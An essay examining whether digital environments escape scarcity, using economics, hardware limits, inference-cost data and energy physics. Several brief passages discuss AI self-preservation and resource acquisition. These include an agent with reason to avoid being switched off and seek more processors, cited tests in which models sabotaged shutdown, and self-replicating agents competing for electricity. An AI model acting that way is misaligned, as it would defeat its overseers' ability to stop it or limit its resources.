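# Whether digital environments are post-scarcity: computing time, memory, delay and interfaces as limits on AI systems

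## What scarcity means, and what a digital environment runs on

Post-scarcity is an economic condition in which most goods are so abundant that everyone can have them for little or nothing. Futurists usually associate the term with automated factories or nanotechnology, but some writers extend it to digital environments, meaning software and data together with the machines that run them. A digital mind is an AI system or simulated brain considered as an agent or subject, whether or not it is conscious. It needs neither food nor farmland, and anyone with its file can copy it for almost nothing. On this view, it would have little to compete for. Other writers reply that a running mind uses processors, memory, network capacity and energy that could have gone to something else, and that it must still wait for signals, tools and people.

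Part of this disagreement is about hardware and part of it is about words, since "scarcity" and "post-scarcity" both have more than one meaning.

### Scarcity as a forced choice

The British economist Lionel Robbins defined economics as the study of human behaviour as "a relationship between ends and scarce means which have alternative uses". Howson (2020) writes in *The Origins of Lionel Robbins’s Essay on the Nature and Significance* that this is still the most widely used definition of the subject.

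Robbins (1932) gave four conditions for an economic problem: a person wants several things, lacks the time and means to get them all, could use the same means for more than one of them, and wants some more than others. Someone with only two wants and ample means for both has nothing to economise. People who are short of manna from heaven have no decision to make about it if they can neither trade it nor save it. Someone whose two wants matter exactly equally is stuck, like the donkey between two bundles of hay. When all four conditions hold, using means for one want requires giving up another.

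A resource is scarce when using it for one purpose means giving up another use that someone wants. In economics, the opportunity cost is the best alternative given up.

This definition does not require a resource to be material, so a digital good can be scarce even though it weighs nothing. Robbins was arguing against an older view of economics as the study of material welfare, and he pointed out that the theory of wages applies to an orchestra as well as to a sewage collector. He also counted using the same means at different times as alternative uses, so an hour on a computer tonight and an hour on it tomorrow morning are different resources.

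Buechner (2014), in *A comment on scarcity*, rejects the premise that every good is scarce and complains that economists adopted Robbins's definition without serious argument. Robbins himself thought that creatures could conceivably exist with so few ends that every good would be free to them.

Scarcity differs from poverty, which is a shortage of one party's means. Even the richest person has only twenty-four hours in a day and must choose how to use them. Price is also an unreliable guide to scarcity. A shop that gives away bread has still used up flour and labour, while a copyright holder may charge heavily for a file that anyone could duplicate in a second. The file's scarcity is artificial, meaning that rules or design impose it on something people could otherwise copy freely.

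A resource can be finite without being scarce. In *Principles of Economics* (1871), the Austrian economist Carl Menger describes a village that needs 1,000 pails of water a day and has a brook that supplies 100,000. The villagers could lose many thousands of pails without going short, so a single pail has no value to them. If their needs grew more than a hundredfold, the same brook would force them to make choices. Menger accordingly defined an economic good as one whose available quantity does not fully meet people's requirements. Judging whether a resource is scarce therefore means estimating demand as well as supply, and for digital minds, demand may well be harder to estimate.

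### Two senses of post-scarcity

In the strong sense, post-scarcity means that nobody has to give up one wanted use of anything for another. In the weak sense, it means that people can meet their ordinary wants at negligible cost but still face trade-offs elsewhere.

Air meets the weak standard for most people on most days, but air as a whole fails the strong one. The atmosphere is finite, yet people on the ground seldom ration it. Robbins called air a "free" commodity "save in very special circumstances", because nobody has to give up an alternative when a cubic foot of it is lost. But a diver has to pay for a compressor and a tank, and the crew of a submarine share a fixed volume. A factory that uses the air above a town to carry off its smoke takes clean air from the residents.

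Perhaps nothing could meet the strong standard. A writer for the Mises Institute, a free-market think tank, imagines a civilisation that captures all the energy of its star. It would still have to divide its energy and computation between interstellar travel, planetary engineering and vast simulations, so the writer concludes that scarcity would remain. *What will be scarce?*, a 2026 essay from MIT FutureTech, argues that material abundance from advanced AI would change which scarcities matter without ending scarcity. One of its examples is a coffee chain that tried to run its shops with fewer workers and more automation, judged this a mistake, and went back to hiring baristas. Machines had made part of the service cheaper, but customers still wanted the hospitality.

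Two people could agree on every fact in these cases and still disagree about whether to call the result post-scarcity. The weak sense is also hard to apply to digital minds because it relies on the word "ordinary". People roughly agree on what ordinary human wants are, but they have no such shared idea for a digital mind, which might want enough computing to hold one conversation or enough to run a million copies of itself.

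### Rival goods and the cost of one more

A good is rival if one party's use makes it unavailable to others at that moment, and non-rival if any number of parties can use it at once. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, explains how Romer, who shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics, built a theory of growth on this distinction. Objects are rival, including a machine, a gallon of gasoline and an hour of a doctor's time. Ideas are non-rival, and Jones's examples include calculus and the design of a computer chip. Elsewhere Jones lists a computer as a rival object, along with a car and an atom of carbon. A chip is therefore rival, although its design is not. Similarly, a running copy of a program is rival because it occupies a machine, while the stored information used to start it is non-rival.

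Romer's argument has a simple mathematical form. Let Y be output, A the stock of ideas, and X all the rival inputs:

Y = F(A, X)

Suppose Y is the number of questions that an AI service answers in an hour. To double it, the operator can build a second, identical data centre. That takes twice the chips, twice the electricity and twice the staff, but no second invention of the program, because both sites can use the same one:

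F(A, 2X) = 2Y

If the ideas improve at the same time, output more than doubles:

F(2A, 2X) > 2Y

This is what economists mean by increasing returns to ideas and objects together. Better software gets more out of the same machines, and the equations set no limit on how much more. They also imply that if X is zero, output is zero, however good the ideas are.

Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit of something. The case for digital abundance starts from the near-zero marginal cost of copying an existing file. Running a copy has its own marginal cost, because every run uses a machine for some time.

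Jones says that rivalry underlies scarcity, but the two are not the same. Rivalry is a property of the good itself, whereas scarcity also depends on how much of the good there is and how much people want. Air is rival because two people cannot breathe the same lungful at once, but it is plentiful enough that neither goes without. A non-rival good can also be artificially scarce, as when a patent keeps a second factory from using a known design.

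### Processors, memory, links, power and cooling

Most large AI systems run in data centres, which are buildings full of computers in racks. Processors carry out calculations. A central processing unit (CPU) handles general work, while accelerators such as graphics processing units (GPUs) perform many simple calculations in parallel, which suits AI. Memory holds the data that the processors are working on, and storage keeps files for later. Links carry data between chips, between racks and to the rest of the world. All this equipment draws electricity and gives off heat, which cooling systems must remove.

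The International Energy Agency (IEA) report *Energy demand from AI* estimates that servers use around 60% of a data centre's electricity on average, storage systems around 5%, and networking equipment up to 5%. Cooling varies far more, from about 7% in efficient hyperscale (very large) centres to over 30% in less efficient centres that companies run for themselves. Batteries and backup generators supply power during outages.

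A traditional data centre draws between 10 and 25 megawatts, according to the IEA, while a large AI centre can draw more than 100 megawatts, using as much electricity in a year as 100,000 households. The equipment is also getting denser. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that by 2027 a single advanced rack, about the size of a large refrigerator, could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. A rack in an AI data centre must shed as much heat as 30 natural gas boilers produce.

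### How a language model runs

A language model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. Training sets these numbers, and they stay fixed while the model is in use. To run the model, an operator loads the weights into the memory of one or more accelerators. The model then takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

*Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) divides inference into two phases. In the first, prefill, the chips process all the input tokens at once. In the second, decode, they generate the output one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before it. The key-value cache, a store of intermediate results, connects the phases and grows with the combined length of input and output. Reasoning models, which generate a long sequence of "thought" tokens before answering,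 go through many more decode steps and need more memory for the cache.

GPT-3, an older model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights. At two bytes each, they fill 350 gigabytes. *LLMCompass* (2024), a paper on modelling the performance of AI hardware, puts the minimum needed to hold them at five Nvidia A100 chips. Those chips can serve more than one user at a time, because operators can process several requests in a batch that shares one loaded set of weights, though each request still needs its own cache.

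Four measures describe what the hardware can do for a model like this.

Engineers measure processing speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOPS), where an operation is a single calculation such as an addition or a multiplication. For each token, GPT-3 performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight, or about 350 billion operations in all. Chips with a combined speed of 350 trillion operations per second would need at least a thousandth of a second for that arithmetic.

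Memory capacity is the amount of data a memory can hold, measured in bytes. A gigabyte (GB) is a billion bytes. Bandwidth is the amount of data that can move per second, measured here in gigabytes per second. Latency is the delay between a request and its result, which inside a computer is a matter of nanoseconds (billionths of a second). High bandwidth can come with high latency. For example, a lorry full of hard drives moves an enormous amount of data for each second of its trip, but the data takes hours to arrive.

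The figures below are ballpark values from Ma and Patterson for three kinds of device. The last column divides capacity by bandwidth.

| Device | Capacity | Read bandwidth | Read latency | Power | Time to read it all once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory, one stack (sits beside an AI chip) | 48 GB | 1,638 GB/s | 10–100 ns | 40 W | 0.03 seconds |
| Ordinary server memory, one DDR5 module | 64 GB | 51 GB/s | 10–100 ns | 12 W | 1.3 seconds |
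| Flash storage, one card | 4,096 GB | 4 GB/s | tens of thousands of ns | 50 W | 17 minutes |

The flash card holds about 85 times as much as the stack of high-bandwidth memory and takes about 35,000 times as long to read in full. A system can therefore have plenty of one resource and very little of another. A figure for "computing power" that covers only operations per second leaves out most of these differences.

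### A question to ask of each resource

In practice, these definitions mean that a resource is scarce at a given time and place if giving it to one running program would deprive another of something it could use. A loss to someone outside the machine also counts. If a household wanted the electricity that a program uses, there is a trade-off even if no other program goes without.

Scarcity may differ from one resource to the next, and for the same resource from one hour to the next. A processor that is idle at three in the morning can run another program without displacing anything on that chip. At noon, with a queue of jobs, it cannot, and the idle time from the night cannot be saved for use then. A set of weights already loaded in memory can serve one more request with few extra resources until the caches fill the memory.

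Delay fits the test less well than the others because it is not a supply that is divided among programs or used up by them. Programs may still compete for the machines closest to whatever they are waiting for.

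## The case that digital environments escape scarcity

The case for digital abundance borrows from economics, game design, biology and engineering. Few writers defend all of it, but at its strongest it has four premises:

1. Information is non-rival, and copying it costs almost nothing.
2. Whatever software can represent, including land and goods in a virtual world, an operator can multiply at will.
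3. AI systems have no metabolism, so they lack the needs behind biological competition.
4. Computing keeps getting cheaper, until its cost stops mattering.

If all four are true, digital minds can have as much of anything digital as they like, and they have no bodily needs that would bring them into conflict with each other or with people. A digital environment would then be post-scarcity, at least in the weak sense.

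### Information that anyone can copy

The idea that information escapes scarcity is older than computers. In an 1813 letter, Thomas Jefferson compared sharing an idea to lighting one person's candle from another's, which gives the second person light without taking any from the first. John Perry Barlow, who co-founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opened his 1994 essay *The Economy of Ideas* with a passage from this letter. Barlow argued that copyright had worked because ideas used to travel in physical containers such as books and records, which were hard to make and easy to count. Computer networks removed the need for these containers. He also thought that information often doesn't have to be scarce to be valuable, since a song or a program can become more valuable as more people know it. Two years later, in *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*,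 he told governments that people could now reproduce and distribute anything the human mind creates "infinitely at no cost".

Economists had a more careful version of the same idea. Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that the ideal price for existing information is zero, apart from the cost of sending it, because another person can use it without depriving anyone. But a price of zero leaves no reward for producing the information. In *Information Rules*, Shapiro and Varian (1999) describe information as costly to produce and cheap to reproduce. Competition between sellers of the same information therefore pushes its price towards zero. In one of their examples, the American phone company Nynex charged $10,000 a disc for its telephone directory on CD in the mid-1980s. Rival publishers then compiled their own, and about a decade later customers could buy one for under $20.

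For stored information, this premise is nearly true. The main exception is the first copy, which somebody has to make. But even the early writers noticed that abundant information makes attention scarce. Shapiro and Varian quote the economist Herbert Simon, who made this point in 1971. Each of the million people who might own the same book still has to find the hours to read it.

A digital mind has a similar problem. The chips in the earlier GPT-3 example need at least a thousandth of a second for the arithmetic on each token. A book of 100,000 tokens would therefore occupy them for at least 100 seconds, and a library of a million such books for more than three years. An operator could give the model the whole library for almost nothing, but the model would still need that processor time to read it.

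### Why game designers ration things they could give away

The operator of a virtual world can give every player a palace by editing a database. Most commercial operators instead make players work for weeks to get a good sword, and they limit how many of the best items exist.

The economist Edward Castronova was among the first to research the economies that result. In *Virtual Worlds* (2001), he studied EverQuest, an online fantasy game whose players sold game money and equipment to each other for dollars on auction sites. He estimated from those prices that players earned the equivalent of about $3.42 an hour, and that output per head in the game's world was between Russia's and Bulgaria's. This wealth consisted of database entries that the operator could have duplicated.

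In *On Virtual Economies* (2002), Castronova argued that constraints are a large part of what players pay a monthly fee for, since a game where players start with every prize has no challenge. This appears to conflict with standard economic theory, in which removing options cannot make people better off because they could always have ignored the ones they did not want.

Designers also have more mundane reasons to create scarcity. A game typically creates new money whenever a player kills a monster or finishes a quest. Unless it also takes money out of circulation, for example through fees, prices keep rising. Operators can also charge for items they keep scarce. Valve, an American game company, sold decorative hats for the characters in its shooting game Team Fortress 2, and players traded some of the rarest for as much as $1,000. In 2004, somebody paid $26,500 for an island in the online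 world Project Entropia.

Whether these economies show that digital scarcity is optional or that people need it seems to depend on what the scarcity is for. An operator who rations hats to make money could clearly stop. Challenge requires difficulty, but it does not require anyone else to go without. A million players can each climb their own copy of the same mountain without using up anything another player needs.

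Status is harder to multiply. If a badge marks the ten best players, giving it to everyone destroys its value. Only one player can be first in a given contest, however cheap computers get. A defender of digital abundance could reply that the operator can also multiply the contests, so that everyone leads in something, or fill the world with artificial admirers. This would satisfy some people, but others seem to care who else is competing and who is watching, judging by the prices of rare virtual hats.

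So virtual economies support the second premise for goods that people want for their own sake, but count against it for rank. They are weak evidence about digital minds, because humans designed them for human customers and digital minds may not want rank.

### Minds without hunger

Much human competition starts with the body's needs, and Heylighen (2026) builds a theory of wants on this fact in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. A living cell constantly rebuilds its own parts, a process biologists call autopoiesis (self-production). It dies if it cannot take in food and energy and get rid of waste. Natural selection removed the organisms that managed this badly, and the survivors inherited drives that help prevent fatal mistakes, as when an animal spits out a bitter berry before the poison can kill it. Organisms also had to compete for resources, so selection favoured those that took resources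 and kept rivals from getting them. Heylighen traces pecking orders, wars and coups to this history.

Language models produce answers for users instead of producing their own parts, and developers select them for usefulness. If anything, he argues, this makes them submissive. A data centre takes in electricity and gives off heat, but its staff and equipment maintain that flow, and the flow doesn't influence the model's decisions. If the power failed, the model would stop and do nothing to restore it, whereas a thirsty animal looks for water.

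A language model is active only while it processes an input, so an operator can store it for a year at very little cost and then run it again, whereas an animal cannot go a year without eating. This difference helps the case for abundance.

But the blackout example also shows that a model can depend on a resource without wanting it, although the two go together in animals. The model depends on electricity as much as a cow depends on grass, even if it never looks for any. If a town and a data centre both need the same megawatt, one of them goes without, whether or not the software wants anything. Heylighen would probably accept this and say that the competition is then between groups of people. That is a good answer to his main target, the fear that current models will fight humans for resources, but the megawatt is still scarce.

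A system without drives can also acquire needs from its goals. Suppose a user asks an AI agent to simulate ten million candidate drug molecules by Friday. The agent will fail if someone switches it off on Wednesday, and it will finish sooner with twice as many processors. Even without hunger or fear of death, the task alone gives it a reason to stay on and get more hardware. This example illustrates instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different final goals give reasons to seek the same means, such as resources.

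Heylighen has two replies to this thesis. The first is that no agent could do the necessary calculation. As he reads it, the thesis requires an agent to judge every possible step by how well it serves one final goal. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has around 4 × 10^88 possible sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10^2000 possibilities. A goal like "remove every obstacle" is even harder to calculate for, because the list of things that could go wrong, from termites to meteorites, has no end.

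His second reply is that language models avoid this explosion by choosing steps that seem plausible in context, given the human writing they learned from, which carries human values. In the standard thought experiment, an AI turns people into paperclips because its goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. He argues that a language model asked to design a paperclip factory would never propose human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in ordinary human planning suggests it.

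The calculations show that nobody can search every path to a goal, but people still save money because they have learned that money is usually useful. An agent could likewise follow a rule of thumb such as "get more processors" without comparing 10^88 alternatives. Plausibility rules out the human flesh but seems to favour the processors. Asking for a bigger budget is a very ordinary step in human plans, so a model that imitates those plans should readily include it. Heylighen could answer that the model would also learn the norms around budgets, and would ask politely instead of stealing. Perhaps it would, but a polite request for more processors is still a claim on something that others may want.

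### Creatures that eat others

In *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)*, the science journalist Morris (2025) also thinks that people project their own biology onto AI, but she attributes this to how humans get their energy. Humans are heterotrophs, organisms that consume other living things, and she argues that this makes us see the world in zero-sum terms, where one side's gain is another's loss. Autotrophs, such as trees and algae, make their own food from sunlight or inorganic compounds. She says they make up about 80% of the living mass on Earth, and takes their success as evidence that intelligence and growth do not require zero-sum competition.

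She argues that today's AI systems pick up the heterotroph's outlook from human data, and from tests and rewards that set agents against each other. A more advanced system could recognise this outlook as foreign. It would then become what she calls a superautotroph, which has a plant's self-sufficiency and an animal's speed, and fights only when threatened.

The argument is weakest where it moves from "does not eat others" to "does not compete with others". Two lions may fight over a zebra without either wanting to eat the other. Morris concedes that autotrophs compete for limited non-living resources, but says they do so passively or cooperatively, such as by growing taller to reach the sun. Forests are a poor example of this, because the sunlight falling on a hectare is fixed on any given day, and the light one tree catches never reaches the seedling underneath, which may die for lack of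 it. This is strictly zero-sum competition between plants. It also affects the 80% figure, since much of the world's plant mass is wood, and trees grow trunks largely to lift their leaves above their neighbours'.

Morris acknowledges that current AI systems rely on power grids, hardware and maintenance, and that even a very advanced one would remain subject to thermodynamics. She would probably reply that such a system would solve its own supply problems. She expects it to move from the grid to its own solar power, nuclear fusion or artificial photosynthesis, and to redesign its hardware so that shortages of particular materials no longer threaten it. In her view, it would prefer this to conflict because stability helps with almost any long-term goal.

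New energy sources would ease the competition. But solar panels take up land, and someone has to build the first ones with today's materials and factories. Two superautotrophs could also want the same desert. Even though neither is a predator, they could still clash, depending on how much each wants and how much there is.

Morris's direct evidence about AI is thin. She worked on the framework with four commercial chatbots, and their output described zero-sum habits in their own reasoning. Grok's output, for example, described a tendency to treat dividing resources as a contest unless prompted to look for cooperative solutions. But Morris had already proposed this diagnosis when the chatbots responded, and she herself cites research showing that language models misreport how they reach their answers.

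Heylighen and Morris also disagree on a point that matters for the third premise. Heylighen thinks that a language model has no self to preserve. Morris thinks that any real intelligence must protect its continued existence, its autonomy and its ability to learn, and she cites tests in which AI models sabotaged attempts to shut them down. If she is right, an advanced AI does have needs, including energy and hardware, and the hope is only that it can meet them without taking from others. The claim that AI has no needs therefore rests on Heylighen's account, which covers current language models and explicitly leaves open that future agents could evolve drives of their own.

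### Too cheap to matter

These needs would cause little trouble if computing cost almost nothing. Chris Anderson, then the editor of *Wired* magazine, argued in *Free* (2009) that when the price of something keeps halving, businesses should treat it as free before it is. He admired the computer scientist Alan Kay, who in the 1970s "wasted" scarce processing power on drawing windows and icons on a screen, which became normal once hardware improved.

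Anderson's reasoning works well for a task of fixed size. The arithmetic behind a spreadsheet was once a serious expense and is now a negligible one. But the bill also depends on how much computing is used. If the price of computing falls by 90% and a mind uses a hundred times as much, its bill goes up tenfold. A digital mind could easily use the extra computing to think for longer or run more copies of itself. The price may not fall forever, either. Heylighen, who thinks fears about AI are overblown, notes that Moore's law, the long trend towards smaller and cheaper transistors, must end as components approach the size of atoms.

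### From stored files to running copies

The inference is weakest where it moves from stored information to running minds. The word "copy" hides the change, because it covers both.

Storing copies of GPT-3 takes much less hardware than running them. A thousand copies of its 350-gigabyte weights file would fit on about 86 of the flash cards that Ma and Patterson describe, and a single copy would be enough, since a thousand machines could load the weights from the same file. Running a thousand separate copies at once, each with its own weights in memory, would take at least 5,000 A100 chips, based on the *LLMCompass* minimum of five per copy. Batching requests would reduce this number considerably, but each extra request would still add to the load on the chips.

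Virtual worlds run into the same limit. In EVE Online, a space game, all the players in a battle share one simulation, and the servers cannot keep up when thousands of ships meet. The game's operator, CCP, then slows time inside the game to as little as a tenth of normal speed. In January 2014, more than 7,000 players took part in a battle that lasted about 21 hours, much of it in slow motion. CCP could have given every player a free battleship by editing its database, but it did not have the processing power to let them all fight at full speed.

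The first two premises therefore make a good case that digital minds need not fight over books, designs, software or virtual palaces as stored data, but they do not cover the work of reading the book or simulating the palace while someone walks around in it. The premise about metabolism does not cover that work either, because it concerns what a mind wants rather than the resources it uses. The argument then depends on falling costs, so its conclusion is a forecast about prices and demand and does not follow from the nature of information.

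A defender can still claim post-scarcity in the weak sense, since a digital mind with modest, fixed wants might one day run so cheaply that nobody would bother to charge for it. But the ease of copying files, which makes digital abundance look plausible, also makes it easy to start more minds. Heylighen warns that if AI agents could replicate themselves and the copies varied, selection could favour whichever spread fastest, and the agents might begin to compete with humans for electricity.

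## Processor time and the energy behind it

Unlike a stored file, a running copy of a digital mind needs processor time for every step it takes, and a processor can't use that time to run another mind. Ordinary computers switch between dozens of programs many times a second, so the programs all seem to run at once, but each gets only a share of the processor's time. If two programs split a busy processor equally and a third joins on the same terms, each share falls from a half to a third, and the first two programs take 50% longer to finish.

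### Many slow minds or a few fast ones

Suppose a data centre can run 1,000 simulated people at human speed, so that each has one second of thought per second. Let C be the number of operations the hardware can carry out per second, and c the number that one second of human thought requires. Then:

copies × speed ≤ C / c

Here C / c is 1,000. The operator could run 1,000 copies at human speed, 100 copies at 10 times human speed, or 10 copies at 100 times human speed. It could also run 500 copies at human speed and 5 at 100 times that. Running 1,000 copies at human speed and 10 at 100 times that would need twice the hardware.

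The 10 fast copies each do a year of thinking in less than four days, while the other 990 are switched off. An operator with a hard problem and a deadline might choose this, but an operator with 1,000 customers who each want a conversation would not.

The example assumes that the work can be divided, so that a hundred times the hardware makes a mind a hundred times as fast. Today's language models fall well short of this. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, modelled the trade-off in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). Its example is a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights. Each user sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back. With B users at once, a round of answers takes whichever of these is longer:

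- 1.5 × B milliseconds for the arithmetic
- 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds for moving data

The 869 milliseconds go on reading the weights from memory, which takes the same time for one user as for a thousand. The formulas give these results:

| Users at once | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second for the whole rack |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,144 | 11,000 |
| 100 | 1,088 | 109,000 |
| 1,000 | 667 | 667,000 |
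| 10,000 | 67 | 667,000 |

Between 1,000 and 10,000 users, speed per user falls in exact proportion to the number of users, so ten times as many users each get a tenth of the speed. But cutting the number of users from 1,000 to 10 less than doubles the speed for those who remain, and it wastes 98% of the rack's output. So this hardware could not turn 1,000 slow copies into 10 that are a hundred times as fast.

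The top of the table also gives some support to the idea of digital abundance. Going from 10 users to 100 slows each of them by only 5%, so an extra copy on a nearly empty rack takes very little from the others. Rivalry becomes strict at around 870 users, or around 130 if each request has 25,000 input tokens. An operator has good reason to fill the rack up to that point, because the chips cost the same however many users there are.

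These formulas describe an ideal machine. After Epoch AI calibrated its model against real tests, its estimate of the rack's output fell by more than a third.

### Permutation City

Much of Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994) is about buying processor time. The rich pay for brain scans that become conscious programs called Copies. A Copy needs no food and can live in any scenery it likes, but someone has to pay for the computing that runs it, which a global exchange sells to the highest bidder. The best hardware takes 17 days to run one day of a Copy's experience.

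The wealthiest Copies have trust funds that own computers. Poor ones move around the world to wherever computing is cheapest that day, and they run much more slowly. A Copy that runs out of money stops, and its file stays in storage until the price falls. Slow Copies are unemployable, so they cannot earn the money to speed up. Copies that run at different speeds socialise in "Slow Clubs", where everyone runs at the speed of the slowest person there. One character expects Copies to eventually compete for computing with people who want to control the weather.

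Some of Egan's Copies give up on the outside world, design their own paradises and ignore how slowly they run. A slow mind does not feel slow to itself, so a Copy with no outside deadlines loses nothing by waiting for cheap computing. This is probably the best reply in the book for a defender of digital abundance. But the Copy still has to pay for every step of thought. Running at a tenth of the speed spreads the cost of a thousand years of experience over ten times as long but does not reduce the total much. The Copy also has to rely on someone to keep the computer running for all that time.

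Egan's characters escape scarcity by no longer depending on hardware. The main character sells rich Copies a place in a computer that will never slow down or stop, based on his theory that a simulated universe continues to exist after its hardware has been switched off. No engineer knows how to run a simulation without hardware. The novel describes a consistent world in which processor time is still scarce even though copying is free, scenery is unlimited and nobody goes hungry, but it is not evidence about real digital minds.

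### The price of a token and the price of an answer

Computing is getting cheaper, at least by some measures. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* cites a Stanford estimate that the price of models about as good as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025.

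A model with a lower price per token can still cost more per answer, because some models use far more tokens than others. Suppose an old model answers a question in 500 tokens at $10 per million, which costs half a cent. A new reasoning model costs $2 per million tokens, 80% less, but uses 10,000 tokens to answer the same question, so its answer costs two cents, four times as much.

Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI therefore counted the tokens as well in their 2026 report, *The Plunging Price of Thought*. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* explains that they looked for the cheapest model that could reach a given score on each of five tests of mathematics, science and game skills. The cost of reaching a fixed score fell by about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold per year. For example, in the first half of 2025, one of OpenAI's reasoning models reached a certain score on GPQA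 Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

To get these savings, a user must always switch to the cheapest model, which few people do. Developers may also train models specifically for well-known tests. The price decline also slows, from 66% a quarter when a model first reaches a score to 32% a quarter two years later. One possible reason, which Emberson and Roodman did not test, is that the first company to reach a new level can charge extra until its rivals catch up.

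Two other studies find slower declines. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) combined test results with old price lists to calculate the cost of running each model on a whole test. They focused on models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. For a given score, the price fell about 5- to 10-fold per year. Estimates varied widely, from 31-fold per year for the highest-scoring group on GPQA Diamond to 1.7-fold for the lowest-scoring group. Their data on software engineering were too sparse to show whether the price fell at all.

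They attribute part of this decline to better algorithms, which made inference about three times cheaper per year, and part to hardware costs, which fell by about 30% per year. Some of the rest seems to have come from competition between sellers, which lowers the price of inference without reducing the computing it uses.

But Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running the best model available at the time rose 3- to 18-fold per year. Better scores required larger models and longer reasoning, which raised costs more than falling token prices lowered them.

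Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used a method closer to a consumer price index. Zhu collected about 21,000 listed prices, estimated each model's capability from its test scores, and measured how the average price per token changed at equal capability. Between January 2025 and July 2026, this price fell by about 40% per year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%, even though the average listed price rose slightly. Buyers got more for their money almost entirely because new models were better, rather than because existing models became cheaper. The price at equal capability fell in jumps as new models arrived, and it did not fall in the first seven months of 2026.

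An early version of Zhu's paper also included a result on the price per completed task. Zhu later withdrew that result because the data could not show whether the price had risen or fallen.

| Estimate | What it prices | Period | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emberson and Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a fixed score | Since 2023 | Down about 92% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A fixed score, from models with the best mix of price and performance | April 2024 to November 2025 | Down 80–90% |
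| Gundlach and colleagues | The best score available at the time | Same | Up 3- to 18-fold |
| Zhu | Average listed price per token at equal capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | Down about 40% |
| Zhu | A completed task at equal capability | April 2025 to July 2026 | Unclear |

Much of this disagreement comes from measuring different prices. The price of an answer of last year's quality is falling sharply, while the price of the best available answer is rising steeply. The average price of everything on sale falls more slowly than the lowest price for a given quality.

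That doesn't explain the whole gap, though. When Zhu tracked only the cheapest capable models, their price per token fell by 37% or 57% a year, depending on capability, still far less than 92%. Different periods and tests probably account for part of the gap. Zhu's figures per task are too limited to explain the difference, as they cover only 14 of the 87 models used for Epoch AI's result and rely on token counts from a single summer.

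The rising cost of the best models may be less worrying than it looks. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, attributes rising costs per task to models taking on longer tasks. It puts the cost of current models at roughly 3% of what a human would cost, for tasks that the models complete successfully half the time. Longer tasks still take more processor time, however. A digital mind would have to spend more each year to keep up with its competitors, even though thinking at the level of 2023's models now costs very little.

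### Chips, electricity and queues

Total spending is also rising. In their *Fortune* commentary *AI doesn’t end scarcity. It relocates it*, Candelon, Andres and Manchon (2026) put capital spending by the five largest technology companies at over $400 billion in 2025 and expected it to grow by another 75% in 2026, to more than $700 billion. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. It spent $433 million in all of 2023.

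Candelon and colleagues write that data centres of all kinds used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before. That is an average of about 55 gigawatts. They expect use to reach about 950 terawatt-hours by 2030, and demand from AI-focused centres to triple. The largest AI data centres are approaching one gigawatt each, which Epoch AI compares to the needs of about a million American homes.

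Even with enough money, this power takes time to obtain. Candelon and colleagues list grid connections, gas turbines and transformers as the current bottlenecks, and note that the IEA already limits its faster growth forecasts because of them. Some trade-offs affect people who may never use AI. In Texas, where drought is a serious problem, data centres could use up to 399 billion gallons of water a year by 2030, compared with 49 billion in 2025.

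AI companies also have to choose between their own customers. The Super Data Science Podcast's *Tokenmaxxing vs AI Hardware Bottlenecks* gives several examples. OpenAI paused new sign-ups for Sora, its video generator, to free GPUs for other uses. GitHub stopped accepting new subscribers to Copilot, its coding assistant. Anthropic described itself as "very compute-constrained". Companies that order more of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs wait 36–52 weeks for delivery.

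Customers can also ration tokens among their own employees. Epoch AI cites reports that Apple lets some software engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens, enough for about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7. That is a generous allowance, but an engineer who reaches the limit during the workday has to decide which work can wait until the next day.

One estimate appears to conflict with these shortages. Epoch AI calculated that the GB200 and GB300 chips in existence at the end of 2025 could have served every token people were using, if all requests were fairly short and went to a model like Kimi K2.6. But those chips could produce 20 billion output tokens a second for short requests and only 500 million for the very long ones that AI agents often make. The chips also belong to different companies, so one company's spare processors are of little use to customers waiting at another.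 Demand for tokens also appears to be growing about tenfold a year, roughly three times as fast as capacity.

A defender of digital abundance could argue that these limits are temporary, because factories can make more chips, utilities can build more power stations, and chips can do more computing with the same electricity. How far that efficiency can improve depends on physics.

### The least energy a computation can use

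In 1961, the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information must produce heat. The minimum for each erased bit is:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin), T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.693. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, the minimum is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.

A memory that consists of a single gas molecule in a box shows where this comes from. The bit is 0 if the molecule is in the left half and 1 if it is in the right half. Erasing the bit means setting it to 0 whatever it was before. You could do this by pushing a piston in from the right until the molecule is confined to the left half. Halving the volume of a one-molecule gas at constant temperature takes at least kT ln 2 of work, which leaves the box as heat.

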